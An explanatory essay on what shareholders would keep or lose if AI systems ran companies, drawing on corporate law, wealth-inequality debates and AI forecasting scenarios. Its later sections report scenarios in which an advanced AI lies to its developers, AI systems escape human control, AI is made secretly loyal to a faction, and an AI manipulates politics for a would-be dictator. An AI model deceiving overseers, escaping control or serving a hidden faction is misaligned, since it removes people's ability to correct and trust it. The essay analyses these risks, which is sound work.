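# Whether human shareholders keep control when AI runs the economy

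## What a share gives its owner, and how the stories of AI-run firms begin

Many forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence describe an economy in which AI systems do the work that employees and managers do now, but companies still have shareholders. Forecasters disagree about what would happen to these shareholders, and they tend to conflate whether shareholders would still get the money with whether they would still decide anything. An AI-run firm is a company in which AI systems make nearly all operating and management decisions, even if people still formally hold offices. What its shareholders might keep or lose depends on what a share gives them now.

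### Income and powers

A share is a fractional interest in a company. The law treats the company as a separate person, so the company owns the factories, patents and bank accounts, and the shareholder owns only the share. The economist Gardiner Means (1931) used Henry Ford as his example in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*. Ford and his family held every share of the Ford Motor Company, but he did not legally own any of its factories.

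Cash-flow rights are the shareholder's claim to dividends, to buybacks (the company's purchases of its own shares) and to whatever is left if the company closes down. The claim is residual, meaning that shareholders get what remains after the company pays what it owes to employees, suppliers, lenders and tax authorities. That remainder may be enormous or nothing. If AI cuts the wage bill while output grows, the gain would most likely go to shareholders, unless somebody else captures it first. Their claim is limited, however, because the directors decide whether to pay a dividend and a shareholder cannot ordinarily demand one.

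Control rights are the shareholder's power to elect and remove directors and to approve mergers and changes to the charter, the company's founding document. Letsou, in *Shareholder Voice and the Market for Corporate Control*, adds the power to change the bylaws and a veto over liquidation and the sale of substantially all the company's assets. He still calls these rights, taken together, very limited. Shareholders can block a merger that the board proposes, but they cannot negotiate one themselves. They also don't usually set prices, hire engineers or choose which software the company runs.

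### From shareholder to manager

More large American companies are incorporated in Delaware than in any other state, so its rules serve as the standard case. Shareholders meet once a year to elect directors, with one vote per share unless the charter provides otherwise. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 211. Meetings of stockholders*, a court can order a meeting if the company goes thirteen months without one. The directors manage the company or oversee those who do. The Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* requires every director to be a natural person (a human being). It also lets the holders of a majority of the shares remove directors with or without cause, though they normally need cause if the directors serve staggered terms. In practice the board appoints and dismisses the chief executive, and the executives run the firm and hire everyone else.

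Shareholders are therefore two steps removed from running the business, and the first step, electing directors, gives them less control than the word "election" suggests. By default the nominees with the most votes win, so a candidate without an opponent needs only one vote. Stuhlmiller, Greco and Guarnera (2026) report in *Annual Meetings of Stockholders* that nearly 66 percent of the companies in the S&P 1500, an index of American shares, now require some form of majority. Even at those companies, a sitting director who fails to win a majority stays on as a "holdover" unless the company has a resignation policy.

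Shareholders can also put pressure on managers by selling. If enough of them sell, the share price falls, which hurts managers whose pay is tied to it. A low price may also attract a bidder, who buys a majority of the shares and uses the votes to install a new board. Shareholders can sue too, since directors owe the company and its shareholders duties of loyalty and care. But courts rarely second-guess business decisions. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* describes this deference, called the business judgment rule, as protecting directors who act loyally and carefully, so a shareholder who merely thinks the board chose badly will usually lose. Small shareholders may not be able to sue at all. Christina Sautter and Aditya Baheti, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in October 2026, observe that the right to submit a proposal, examine a company's records or sue on its behalf now depends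 on how much stock one owns.

A fight over a mining company shows how the parts work together. In late 1987 Blasius Industries, which held 9.1 percent of Atlas Corporation, wanted Atlas to borrow heavily, sell assets and hand the cash to its shareholders. Atlas's managers were unenthusiastic about the plan. On December 30 Blasius delivered a consent form to enlarge the board from seven seats to fifteen, the most the charter allowed, and fill the eight new seats with Blasius's nominees. The changes would take effect if the holders of a majority of the shares joined in. The next day the board met by telephone and added two directors of its own, which left room for only six Blasius nominees, too few for a majority.

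In *Blasius Industries, Inc. v. Atlas Corporation*, Chancellor William Allen (1988) found that the directors had acted in good faith and reasonably feared that Blasius's plan would badly damage the company. He still voided their move, because the board's superior knowledge of the business is irrelevant to who should sit on the board. Blasius then narrowly lost the count of shareholder consents. The court had protected the shareholders' power to choose directors, but it could not give the challenger a majority and did not try to run Atlas.

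### Voice and exit

In the same opinion, the chancellor wrote that shareholders can generally protect themselves against a badly performing company only by selling their shares or voting to replace the board. Velasco, in *The Fundamental Rights of the Shareholder*, ranks the rights to elect directors and to sell above all others. The economist Albert Hirschman gave these two kinds of response general names in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Exit means leaving, which for a shareholder means selling, and voice means voting and speaking up.

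Hirschman came to the idea through a puzzle about the Nigerian railways, which Justin Fox recounts in The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman*. The railways performed poorly despite competition from trucks, which should have forced them to improve. But the commercial shippers, who were the customers most likely to complain, were the first to switch to trucks, and the state subsidized the railways, so their managers did not much mind the lost revenue. Exit thus reduced voice without putting pressure on the managers. Hirschman saw something similar in the stock market, where the best-informed owners of a declining company follow the "Wall Street rule" and sell, leaving the bad management with its least attentive shareholders.

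Economists have since come to see exit, or selling one's shares, as a stronger influence on managers. Admati and Pfleiderer (2009), in *The "Wall Street Walk" and Shareholder Activism*, model a large shareholder who has private information about the company and can credibly threaten to sell. The threat alone often reduces the conflict of interest between managers and owners, though its effect depends on whether the managers' conduct is desirable or undesirable for shareholders. Exit works only on managers who care about the share price because it affects their pay, their jobs or the company's ability to raise money. That condition is easy to overlook while managers are human and paid partly in stock.

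### How little most shareholders decide already

The best-known study of what owners control in practice is *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (Berle and Means, 1932). It argued that the large corporation had split ownership, leaving shareholders with the interests in the enterprise while another group held the powers over it. Berle and Means wrote that the investor might become a mere recipient of "the wages of capital".

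The figures come from the 1931 article, which sorted the 200 largest American corporations outside banking and finance by who could actually select the board. Management controlled 44 percent of the companies, which held 58 percent of the combined wealth of all 200. A person or group owning half or more of the stock controlled only 11 percent. In most of the rest, control belonged to a large minority holder or depended on a legal device such as non-voting stock. Means had reasonably reliable information for only about two-thirds of the companies and admitted that many entries were careful guesses, but the pattern would hold even if a good number of them were wrong.

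His account of how managers can hold power without owning much doesn't assume bad faith. At the end of 1929, the largest shareholder of the Pennsylvania Railroad held 0.34 percent of the stock, and the twenty largest together held 2.7 percent. A small shareholder in such a company could ignore the annual meeting, attend and cast a vote that counted for almost nothing, or sign a proxy, a form that hands the vote to somebody else. The existing management picked the committee that received the proxies, so it in effect chose its own successors, and shareholders merely approved the choice.

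Shareholder revolts did happen. In 1929 John D. Rockefeller Jr., who held 14.5 percent of the stock of Standard Oil of Indiana, won the support of 59 percent of all outstanding votes and drove out its chairman, Colonel Robert Stewart. Gardiner Means doubted that a man with less money and prestige could have done it with a holding that size.

The split matters because it changes how the people in control can make the most money. *The Divergence of Interest Between Ownership and Control*, a chapter of the 1932 book, gives an example. Suppose the people in control own 60 percent of a company and sell it a property at a price that gives them an unfair profit of $1 million. As shareholders they bear $600,000 of the company's loss, so they come out $400,000 ahead at the other shareholders' expense. With a 1 percent stake, they would come out $990,000 ahead. The smaller the controllers' share of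 the cash flow, the more they gain by taking from the company instead of earning for it. Economists call this an agency problem, in which someone acts on another's behalf but has aims of his own. According to *The Invention of Corporate Governance*, a history of the field, Berle and Means looked mainly to the law for a remedy, while Michael Jensen and William Meckling in 1976 emphasized private arrangements such as financial incentives for managers.

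It is debatable whether the pattern of the 1930s still holds, a question Cheffins raises in *The Rise and Fall (?) of the Berle–Means Corporation*. Large funds now hold many of the shares that individuals once held. But shareholders still rarely oppose directors in large numbers. Between January 1 and May 15, 2026, board nominees at companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares, received 95.7 percent support on average, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Director Elections* (2026). Boardroom Alpha's *2026 Proxy Season Scorecard* (2026) tracked 8,167 votes on individual directors and found 18 directors with less than 50 percent support.

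Shareholders who put their own proposals on the ballot do little better. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2026 Proxy Season Review* (2026) tracked 622 such proposals in the first half of the year. Those that came to a vote averaged 24 percent support, and 30 won a majority. The winners mostly concerned voting rules, such as whether all directors should stand for election every year. The Forum's *Season-end Summary of Shareholder Voting on 14a-8 Proposals* calls a shareholder proposal "close to a dead letter" unless it falls within a short list of such topics.

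These numbers do not prove that the vote is worthless, since owners may approve of most directors, and directors may behave well because they know owners could vote against them. Shareholders do use their veto when a lot of money depends on a single decision. In 2025 the owners of Core Scientific, a data center company, voted down its sale to the AI computing firm CoreWeave. In January 2026 the eye-lens maker STAAR Surgical failed to win its shareholders' approval for a sale to Alcon, after a fund with 27.5 percent of the stock campaigned against it. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2026 Proxy Season Trends* (2026) describes both votes.

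Ordinary shareholders therefore have only a little control over companies even before AI runs them. A nominal owner holds valid shares and may receive income from them, but cannot in practice change what the company does. Most small shareholders, individually, already fit that description. Collectively, shareholders can occasionally veto a decision and, rarely, revolt, which makes the people who run companies more cautious. AI could still take away this collective power. A forecast that ordinary investors will "lose control" of their companies has to mean this loss, since they have little other control.

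### The handover

Stories about AI-run firms tend to begin similarly. The fullest version is *A brief history of the automated corporation*, a fictional history written as if in 2041. Its order of events matters more than its dates. First, employees consult AI systems in their daily work, and companies collect data on exactly what they want from each task. Managers then reshape the work to suit automation. Next, AI systems advise on what else to automate. Human experts monitor the automated processes and correct errors until AI takes over most of the monitoring too.

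Many companies still have bosses who are slow to adopt technology, and a good number of these companies fail because they cannot match their rivals' prices. The first firms without any human workers, in 2032, are mostly gimmicks and do not do especially well. Within a few years, though, many companies have a human board at the top, some human employees at the bottom and practically nobody in between. Nearly every country in the story still requires human directors, much as Delaware does now. These directors increasingly let AI do much or all of their work, so the requirement guarantees only that a human signs the decisions, whoever or whatever makes them.

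The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a similar company in his essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, but reaches it through a different argument. He assumes that AI systems can do nearly anything a person can, and asks what would follow from a company's ability to copy them. Google could replace its 30,000 middle managers with copies of one AI executive, and a central AI could absorb what all the copies learn. Successful firms could also copy themselves, which human firms do badly because their skills and culture depend on their people. Patel expects competition to favor such firms strongly. He does not think one of them must take over the whole economy, because a company's internal plans still need profits and losses as an outside check.

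Patel gives his picture a 25 percent chance of being roughly right, and the fictional history comes with a note that it is not a prediction. The mechanism they share is plausible enough without the details. If AI management is cheaper and better, a company whose owners insist on human managers will lose to its rivals. Shareholders therefore have good reason to want AI managers, and nobody has to seize anything from them at this stage.

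The handover also leaves the legal powers of shareholders and directors unchanged. Shareholders still elect directors, who can still, on paper, replace whoever or whatever manages the firm. Shareholders hardly appear in either story, but Patel discusses them in a footnote. He argues that the agency problem disappears inside the firm, because the copies all pursue the company's interest. Between the firm and its owners, he argues, it gets worse, because the AI executives know everything about the business while outside shareholders know "roughly nothing". This is the old separation of ownership and control, but with a far larger difference between what managers and owners know.

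The stories then end in one of three ways. In the first, the shareholders stay in place and grow rich from companies they no longer need to staff or manage. In the second, a few people who command the AI systems hold the real power, regardless of who owns the shares. In the third, the companies keep growing and trading for ends that serve no human owner, and even the richest shareholders are pushed aside.

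Four questions make these endings comparable:

- **Who receives the income?** Profits on the books are not enough to settle this, because a company can earn a fortune and pay out nothing.
- **Who can change the company's course?** The 1931 test was to find out who could actually select the board. In an AI-run firm one must also find out who can replace the AI managers or give them new instructions, and whether the board is able to do either.
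- **Who can leave with their money?** Any one shareholder can sell if there is a buyer at a fair price. Shareholders as a body cannot, since every sale needs somebody to take over the shares.
- **Who enforces the claim?** Blasius had a court that was willing to overrule Atlas's board. Without a duty that someone can enforce, Berle and Means warned, a share is a piece of paper, worth only what the goodwill or the self-interest of the people in charge makes it worth.

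## The view that owners stay in place and grow rich

The mildest of the three endings needs almost no change in company law. Shareholders keep their shares, companies earn far more, and the money still reaches the people who own them. Many writers who expect this are uneasy about it, because an economy that pays owners but doesn't need workers may leave everybody at roughly the rank they held when AI took over the work. Their argument that owners would do well is still strong, if AI and governments behave as these writers assume.

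### Money that buys results directly

L Rudolf L set out the basic argument on the blog No Set Gauge. If AI can do nearly all paid work better, faster and more cheaply than people can, L Rudolf L expects money to matter more than it does now, though others expect it to stop mattering. The reason is that money is surprisingly bad at buying talent today. Talent is scarce and hard for outsiders to recognize, and gifted people often have aims that no salary will change. For example, Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion in 2000, when his rocket company Blue Origin began, two years before SpaceX. Blue Origin had more money than SpaceX for most of its history but still fell far behind.

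AI would remove these obstacles. Anyone who can pay for the chips could run copies of the best AI scientist, competition among copies would keep the price low, and the AI would do dull work as readily as brilliant work. A venture capital fund could pay for hundreds of AI-run start-ups without needing founders.

The same change would close the routes by which people without money have risen. Founders, scientists and writers have succeeded by doing work that rich people could not simply pay someone to do. L Rudolf L doesn't expect politics to equalize wealth, because large past reductions in inequality came from total war, revolution, state collapse and plague. The best case would be "a more unequal, unprecedentedly static, and much richer Norway", where everyone lives well off a resource that needs no workers, and a person's standing depends on what their family owned before the change.

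This argument is about what owners can buy, which is different from what they can decide inside the companies they own. A shareholder whose dividends pay for a thousand AI engineers can get a lot done, even if she has no influence over the company that pays the dividends. But she still needs either the dividends or a buyer for her shares.

### Equal advice and frozen shares

The argument so far implies that the rich will be powerful, but not that the same people will stay rich. Scott Alexander argues for the second claim in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, his reply to L Rudolf L on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. If everybody has about equally good AI investment advice, everybody earns the same return, and no fortune grows faster than another.

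Suppose one person owns W, everybody together owns T, and all wealth earns the same yearly return r. If everyone reinvests everything, after n years the person owns W × (1 + r)^n and the world owns T × (1 + r)^n. The growth factor cancels, so the person's share is still W/T.

At 30 percent annual growth, a rate chosen only for illustration, $100,000 grows 190-fold in 20 years, to about $19 million. If the world's wealth starts at $500 trillion, a round figure, and grows at the same rate, it reaches $95 quadrillion. The investor owns one five-billionth of the world's wealth both at the start and after 20 years.

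The holder is much richer in anything that AI can make more of. For things in fixed supply the gain may be nothing, because if all the bidders for a beach house have 190 times as much money, its price can rise 190-fold too. The result also depends heavily on everybody saving and earning at the same rate:

| The holder's wealth grows each year by | Everyone else's grows by | Holding after 20 years | The holder's share of world wealth |
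|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | $19.0 million | unchanged |
| 20%, after spending a third of the return | 30% | $3.8 million | falls to about a fifth of what it was |
| 30% | 35% | $19.0 million | falls to under half of what it was |

The last two cases can occur even when everyone gets equally good advice. A family that lives on its investments cannot save as much of its income as a billionaire can. An adviser who spots a promising private company can't help a client the company won't accept as an investor.

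Astral Codex Ten gives eight reasons to doubt that wealth rankings will freeze, and some threaten owners much more than others. AI may kill everyone, or benevolent AI may rule so completely that property loses its meaning. Governments may tax wealth faster than it grows. Alexander considers this pretty likely, since voters would have less reason to spare the rich once growth no longer depended on them. Rich people may split their fortunes among many children. Space colonies, abundance or virtual worlds may make differences in wealth matter less.

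His remaining objection is that people who start with nothing can end up with very unequal wealth even if everyone earns the same return. Suppose the state pays everyone $50,000 a year and capital grows a thousandfold in a year. Someone who invests half of the first payment starts the second year with $25 million, while a neighbor who spent it all has only the next $50,000. Those who began saving early would also be far richer than those born later. Alexander's later Astral Codex Ten essay, *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, places capture by oligarchs on a "tiny shoreline" between annihilation and plenty for all.

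### Why some owners would gain on others

Thomas Piketty claimed that wealth keeps concentrating unless redistribution, wars or spendthrift heirs interrupt it. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel (2025) say they think he was wrong about the past, because capital needed workers to use it. A third hammer adds little when a worker has two hands, so as the rich accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose. Robots that need no workers would remove this limit, and wealth could then keep concentrating.

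The strength of the brake depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms switch from workers to machines when wages rise relative to the cost of machines. If a 10 percent rise leads firms to use 20 percent more equipment per worker, the elasticity is about 2. In the standard model, doubling the capital per worker then raises capital's income relative to labor's by about 41 percent. With an elasticity of one half, the same doubling halves that ratio. Most estimates for the past are well below 1, as the economist Albrecht (2026) notes in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to push the elasticity above 1. If that happens, owners of capital, who have historically received 20 to 40 percent of income in rich countries, would eventually receive nearly all of it.

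Inequality between individual owners would stabilize only if everyone faced the same tax rate, avoided shocks to their wealth, saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return. Even then, the Gini coefficient of income, which is 0 when everybody gets the same and 1 when one person gets everything, might settle at about 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

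Trammell and Patel doubt that the rich and everyone else would save at the same rate and earn the same returns. Rich people have tended to save more, and large investors can buy into young private companies that are closed to others. Today, some of the biggest new fortunes go to new founders instead of existing investors. That would end once the entrepreneurs were AI systems that people could own and bequeath.

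Investors with identical advice may also take different risks. Under the Kelly rule, an investor stakes the amount on a risky bet that maximizes the expected logarithm of her wealth. If she stakes too little, her wealth grows slowly, and if she stakes far too much, she eventually goes broke. Given equal saving and equal opportunities, investors who stay close to the rule will almost certainly own nearly everything in the very long run. An ordinary shareholder could therefore grow rich in dollars while her share of total wealth steadily shrinks.

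Many people would have few shares to start with. In 2023 the wealthiest 1 percent of American households held 54 percent of household-owned public stock, the next 9 percent held 39 percent, and the poorer half held 1 percent. About half of the poorer half's wealth is real estate, mostly their own homes, and a cheap house contributes nothing to making chips or robots. The forecast that owners will grow rich therefore applies mainly to the richest tenth of households.

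Albrecht objects that the essay jumps to an extreme endpoint. As long as workers still earn something, labor's share can vanish only if capital keeps accumulating forever. That requires the return on capital, after wear and obsolescence, to stay above what savers demand, perhaps 3 to 5 percent a year, no matter how much capital already exists. Fast progress lowers that return by making last year's machines obsolete. Capital's share could climb to 60 or 70 percent and stop there.

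Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, doubts the endpoint because people want things that other people make and do. The economist Alex Imas described some evidence for this to Patel in a June 2026 interview. In his experiment, people valued a one-off art print much more if a person had made it than if AI had. But the price of the human-made print fell a lot when there were 500 copies.

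These are good objections to the claim that owners will receive everything, but they are much weaker against the claim that owners will grow rich, since 70 percent of a vastly larger total would be more than enough.

### A human board and an automated company

The economic arguments treat the company as a means of passing income to its owners. *A brief history of the automated corporation*, the fictional history set in 2041, describes the company itself in more detail. In its account, only two small pioneering countries have dropped the requirement for human directors, and several countries still require human officers too. By then, human directors leave much of their work to AI. A tiny fraction of corporations have no human control even in theory.

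Governments still regulate companies in the story. The biggest companies have the most data on good management and so are best placed to start new firms, and huge conglomerates form until regulators break them up. Regulators do this more willingly than in the human era, because a break-up now usually reduces efficiency less. After a wave of scandals in 2036, the United States and the European Union make suppliers of AI services liable when those services help a client break the law. A gray market of small suppliers then serves the less scrupulous firms, and these suppliers go bankrupt when a client gets caught.

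The story mentions owners only in passing, noting that running one of these gray-market suppliers was a good bet for them despite the bankruptcies. Readers never learn whether the owners of the large companies receive dividends, vote or know what their directors have signed. The story is as consistent with directors ignoring shareholders as it is with shareholders growing rich. It does make it plausible that company law, lawsuits and antitrust enforcement could outlast human management by years.

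### Being paid and being in charge

Trammell and Patel write mostly about what owners are paid. The owners in their essay save, invest and leave money to heirs. Trammell and Patel favor redistributing capital itself partly because this would spread "real power" as well as income, but they do not explain how a shareholder would use that power inside a company.

In the June interview, Patel gave an example of an owner who does decide what happens to his company's wealth. Mark Zuckerberg, as Meta's controlling shareholder, could have Meta pay out its wealth as dividends and spend his portion. He prefers to let the wealth compound and have Meta build more data centers. Meta's other shareholders did not make that choice, though they may profit from it as much per share as he does.

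L Rudolf L claims that owners would gain power as well as income. They would have more power than today's rich, at least over physical and intellectual achievements, though not necessarily over other people if liberal institutions stay strong. The wealthy also have control in the epilogue to a scenario called AI 2040, where people can trade their claims on space for assets on Earth, so some buy up other people's galaxies. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects that whether such claims can be traded is a design choice.

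Other writers propose ways to give owners a say. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, suggests that companies developing artificial general intelligence, or AGI, should have shareholders from many countries and stronger corporate governance. His plan relies on existing property norms because people have already tested them in practice, as *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique* explains. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a national AI wealth fund. The bill follows a proposal that would make the public "owners with a voice" in the largest AI firms, according to LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*.

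### What the view takes for granted

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises and calls it basic math. He objects to the premises, several of which they leave unstated. The most important premises for shareholders are that AI stays obedient, that somebody honors property claims, and that ordinary investors can buy the assets that grow.

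An AI-run firm will pay its owners only if its AI managers cooperate. Zvi expects that AI systems with the right to own property would end up with all the capital, since they would be the best investors. Stratechery finds it odd that AI with such abilities would stay under human control at all. Even if AI is obedient, it matters whom it obeys. Astral Codex Ten observes that an AI company always has an interest in telling its AI to obey the company, and that a government likewise has an interest in making itself the one obeyed. An AI that obeys either one serves shareholders only as far as that company or government wants it to.

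Owners also need their property claims to survive. Zvi quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares asserting legal ownership against a superintelligence to waving a crayon-written card at the sea. *On owning galaxies* says it shows a lack of imagination to think that AI shares will one day buy galaxies. Even a claim that everyone honors is worth only what its terms promise. OpenAI, for example, used to cap its investors' returns at 100 times their money, with all further profits going to its nonprofit arm.

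The most recent evidence bears on the assumption that owners have access to the right assets. In December 2025 Trammell and Patel complained that the sultan of Oman could invest directly in Elon Musk's AI company xAI, while Americans could not do so through their workplace retirement accounts. This complaint was out of date by June 12, 2026, when SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, began trading publicly. It raised about $75 billion at a valuation of roughly $1.77 trillion, according to Space Daily's *SpaceX is being fast-tracked into major stock indexes* (2026). In July SpaceX joined the Nasdaq 100, a widely followed stock index, and its inclusion could add it to many retirement portfolios, according to ABC News' *SpaceX joins the Nasdaq 100, clearing way for potential investment influx* (2026).

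Trammell told Patel that buying a share of the whole market is "already not that hard", because private companies account for well under 20 percent of the total value of all but the smallest firms. He also expects the leading AI developers to go public before long. Once they do, ordinary savers can share in any further growth, but the gains from SpaceX's rise to $1.77 trillion had already gone to people who held shares before it listed.

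## The view that a small group ends up with the real power

The best-known scenario in which a few people end up in charge is the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). In it, investors who bought the right AI shares early still grow rich, but they have no say over the AI. The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads the world in AI. In the slowdown ending, the AI does what people tell it, and a committee of ten to twenty people is in charge. In the other ending, the AI systems escape human control. Kokotajlo and colleagues present the slowdown ending as their best guess at how the world might muddle through. They do not recommend it, and they consider its assumptions about making AI obedient optimistic.

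### How the committee comes to power

In autumn 2027, OpenBrain's staff find evidence that their most advanced AI is lying to them. The committee overseeing the company votes 6–4 to slow down, and OpenBrain goes back to a weaker AI whose reasoning people can read. The delay erases the company's lead over its Chinese rival, so the President looks for another advantage. He uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defense, to effectively shut down the advanced AI projects of the next five American companies. OpenBrain buys most of their computing power, and its share of the world's supply for AI rises from 20 to 50 percent.

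The leaders of the five companies accept token payments for their computing power, though they could have gone to court or held out for very high prices. In exchange, they and much of their staff join OpenBrain under a new governance structure. The executives gain these places by giving up computing power that belonged to the companies. Suppose a company gives up chips worth $100 billion for $1 billion. An executive who owns 1 percent of the stock loses $990 million on paper and joins the people who will command superhuman AI. The other shareholders lose about $98 billion and get nothing in return. This is the conflict of interest that Berle and Means described, except that the insiders gain power instead of money.

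Those shareholders might have a good legal case, since courts defer only to directors who act loyally. But they would be challenging a deal the President had arranged in the name of national security, and they would have little time. By April 2028, five months after the deal, OpenBrain's AI is far better than the best humans in every field.

The deal also forces OpenBrain to settle whom the AI obeys. Its model specification, the document that sets out how the AI should behave and whose instructions rank highest, is vague about this but seems to put the company's leaders at the top. The enlarged Oversight Committee has five to ten technology executives, from OpenBrain and its former rivals, and five to ten government officials, including the President. The full committee must approve any change to the specification. Orders formally approved by the committee rank first, followed by orders from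 project leaders and then orders from anyone else in the project. The AI must not help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future AI systems. Committee members can read each other's conversations with the AI, so that nobody can secretly use it to plot against the rest.

The committee's AI could be the best campaign adviser in the world, so the committee then has to decide how to handle the 2028 election. It gives both major parties the same access, partly out of idealism and partly because members fear that someone would expose any favoritism. When voters ask the Vice President who controls the AI, he alludes to a group of experts. His opponent wants Congress to take over from this unelected committee, but the Vice President wins easily.

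By 2029 the stock market has soared and some billionaires have become trillionaires, but they stand "below the tiny circle of people who actually control the AIs". The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, calls this outcome a committee takeover in its short summary, although the committee uses its power in ways that are largely good for the world.

### Why shares give no place in the chain of command

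Employees of an ordinary company answer to its shareholders through the chief executive and the board. They obey because the company pays them and can dismiss them. OpenBrain's AI workers obey because they were trained to, and the specification that sets whose orders come first does not mention shareholders.

Suppose OpenBrain's shareholders elected a new board and got the chief executive replaced. If the new chief executive inherited the old one's place on the committee, the shareholders would have changed one seat out of ten to twenty. The AI would still rank the new chief executive's orders below the committee's. Government officials would hold about half of the other seats, and shareholders couldn't vote them out. Even the one seat is uncertain, because Kokotajlo and colleagues don't explain how members join or leave. If approval by the full committee must be unanimous, a member loyal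 to the shareholders could block changes to the specification, but the other members could keep giving orders under the existing one.

Shares remain very useful as money. In February 2028 OpenBrain is worth $10 trillion, and a fraction of a percent of its stock is enough to buy the car factories it wants to convert to robot production. Its shareholders profit hugely but own the company in name only. Rockefeller's large holding helped him drive out a chairman in 1929, but a trillionaire in this scenario cannot buy that kind of influence, because owning more stock does not raise her in the AI's ranking.

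This result depends on how people write the specification. If it puts the lawfully elected board at the top, shareholders could still influence the AI by electing directors. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, guessed that companies would keep telling their AI to serve users well, obey the law and defer to some sort of corporate board. He made the guess in a 2026 online discussion about whether AI shares could one day buy galaxies. He also expected the board to bring in the government once officials understood what was at stake.

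### Whether the committee would keep money working

A reader in the same discussion was puzzled that Alexander defended the survival of property. The reader had taken the slowdown ending to mean that shareholders no longer mattered and that the committee had replaced them as the ruling class, much as industrial capitalists once replaced the landed aristocracy.

Alexander replied that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, could not seize power alone. He would need at least part of the existing system, meaning the kind of government and business leaders on the committee, some of whom might be OpenAI's largest shareholders. These leaders might keep money working for the same reasons the existing system does now. Alexander also pointed to the scenario's trillionaires as evidence that wealth still exists at the end.

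His answer makes it plausible that money survives, but it does not show that any particular shareholder would keep their wealth. A committee of rich people has a reason to protect its members' property. It has less reason to protect a retired teacher's shares, which it could tax or dilute without abolishing money. In the scenario, for example, the shareholders of the five rival companies lose most of the value of their computing power, while OpenBrain's stock can still be used to buy factories.

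Others in the discussion disagreed about how a small group in command of AI would divide the gains. One thought the members might use existing shareholdings as a ready-made rule, especially if they were directors who felt accountable to shareholders. Another replied that they would more naturally divide the gains equally among themselves. If the group owned 2 percent of the company, outside shareholders would get 98 percent of the gains under the first rule and nothing under the second. Directors with a strong sense of duty might still choose the first rule, but shareholders could not force them to.

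### Whether one person could do it alone

Alexander claims that a chief executive needs allies because a change to the AI's instructions would have to get past the company's alignment team (the staff who train the AI to behave as intended), its shareholders and the government. Alexander expects all of them to object. A chief executive who wanted the AI to obey him personally would have to replace the alignment team with people who were loyal and extremely competent, because a mistake could destroy him along with everyone else. The new team would then need months to change every important model without anyone else in the company asking questions or alerting the authorities.

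The chief executive would also struggle to find a good time to act, because acting early would mean keeping the secret for years and waiting would mean acting under close government scrutiny. He would risk prison when he could simply accept a vast fortune. Alexander noted that several earlier OpenAI alignment teams had criticized Altman, quit and founded competitors, so the staff seem unlikely to silently help him betray the country.

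Alexander's critics answered that Stalin took over the Soviet Union largely by placing loyal people in key posts, and that a chief executive already has much of that power inside his company. They also doubted that a fortune would satisfy somebody who could rule the world. One critic raised a possibility that matters more for shareholders, which is that even if a chief executive could not turn the AI against his own company, the company as a whole might turn it against everybody else. Most of the obstacles Alexander cited are people inside the company, so they would protect outsiders much less if the insiders were all on the same side.

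In *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, some of Alexander's own colleagues at the AI Futures Project put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2 and 20 percent, assuming that AI itself does not take over. They put it higher if small groups are included. In the accompanying story, which Alexander helped to write, the takeover requires that developers can give AI the goals they want and that other people cannot reliably check those goals. It also requires one company to have a large lead and a chief executive who wants power badly enough to seize it.

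The first two conditions are in tension. If nobody can check an AI's goals, the chief executive cannot be sure that it is loyal to him either. The AI Futures Project admits that a takeover by a man with a loyal AI would look the same from outside as one by an AI that was using him, and hopes this will deter some people. A commenter on *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* objected that people losing power on such a scale would notice something was wrong. The reply was that the AI in the story is superhumanly good at politics, which answers the objection only for an AI with that ability.

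### When a few people no longer need the many

Alexander's obstacles are mostly people who might refuse to help, and AI could make those people unnecessary. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, developed this argument in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). Hadshar notes in *Extreme power concentration* that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and that running Amazon takes 1.5 million. Anyone with plans that large must convince many others that the plans are at least acceptable. With enough AI workers, a small group could carry out a plan that most people would find abhorrent.

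The same change could occur inside companies and governments. Executives could replace employees with AI systems until a handful of people directed everything. Some AI systems might be secretly loyal to one person or faction while appearing to serve everybody. Secrecy would be unnecessary if the official rules already required the AI to obey one person and didn't require it to put the law first.

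Alexander considered plans that wait until AI does most of the alignment work, but thought they relied on implausible assumptions about who would have which permissions. The disagreement is therefore largely about ordinary security inside AI companies, such as whether one executive can give the most capable AI orders that nobody else sees. *AI 2027* addresses this by letting committee members read one another's records, which protects them from each other but does little for anyone outside the committee.

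Hadshar's own scenario illustrates how even a seat on such a committee may give its holder little power. In 2029 a fictional company, Apex AI, gains an early lead, and the US government brings all American AI development under an Oversight Council of officials and executives. Apex gets only three of the nine seats, but it also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers, which quietly favor its interests. The President wants to block Apex's merger with a rival, but he drops the idea when the council's economic models predict that blocking it would cause a collapse. By 2035 Apex's executives could seize control openly, but they don't need to. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026) describes this kind of leverage more generally as control over AI services that governments and industries cannot do without.

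In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025, Hadshar said she did not expect countries like the United States to take away the vote. She imagined elections in which candidates compete to offer the best state handouts, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. Shareholders could similarly keep casting real votes at meetings and receiving good dividends without influencing anything important.

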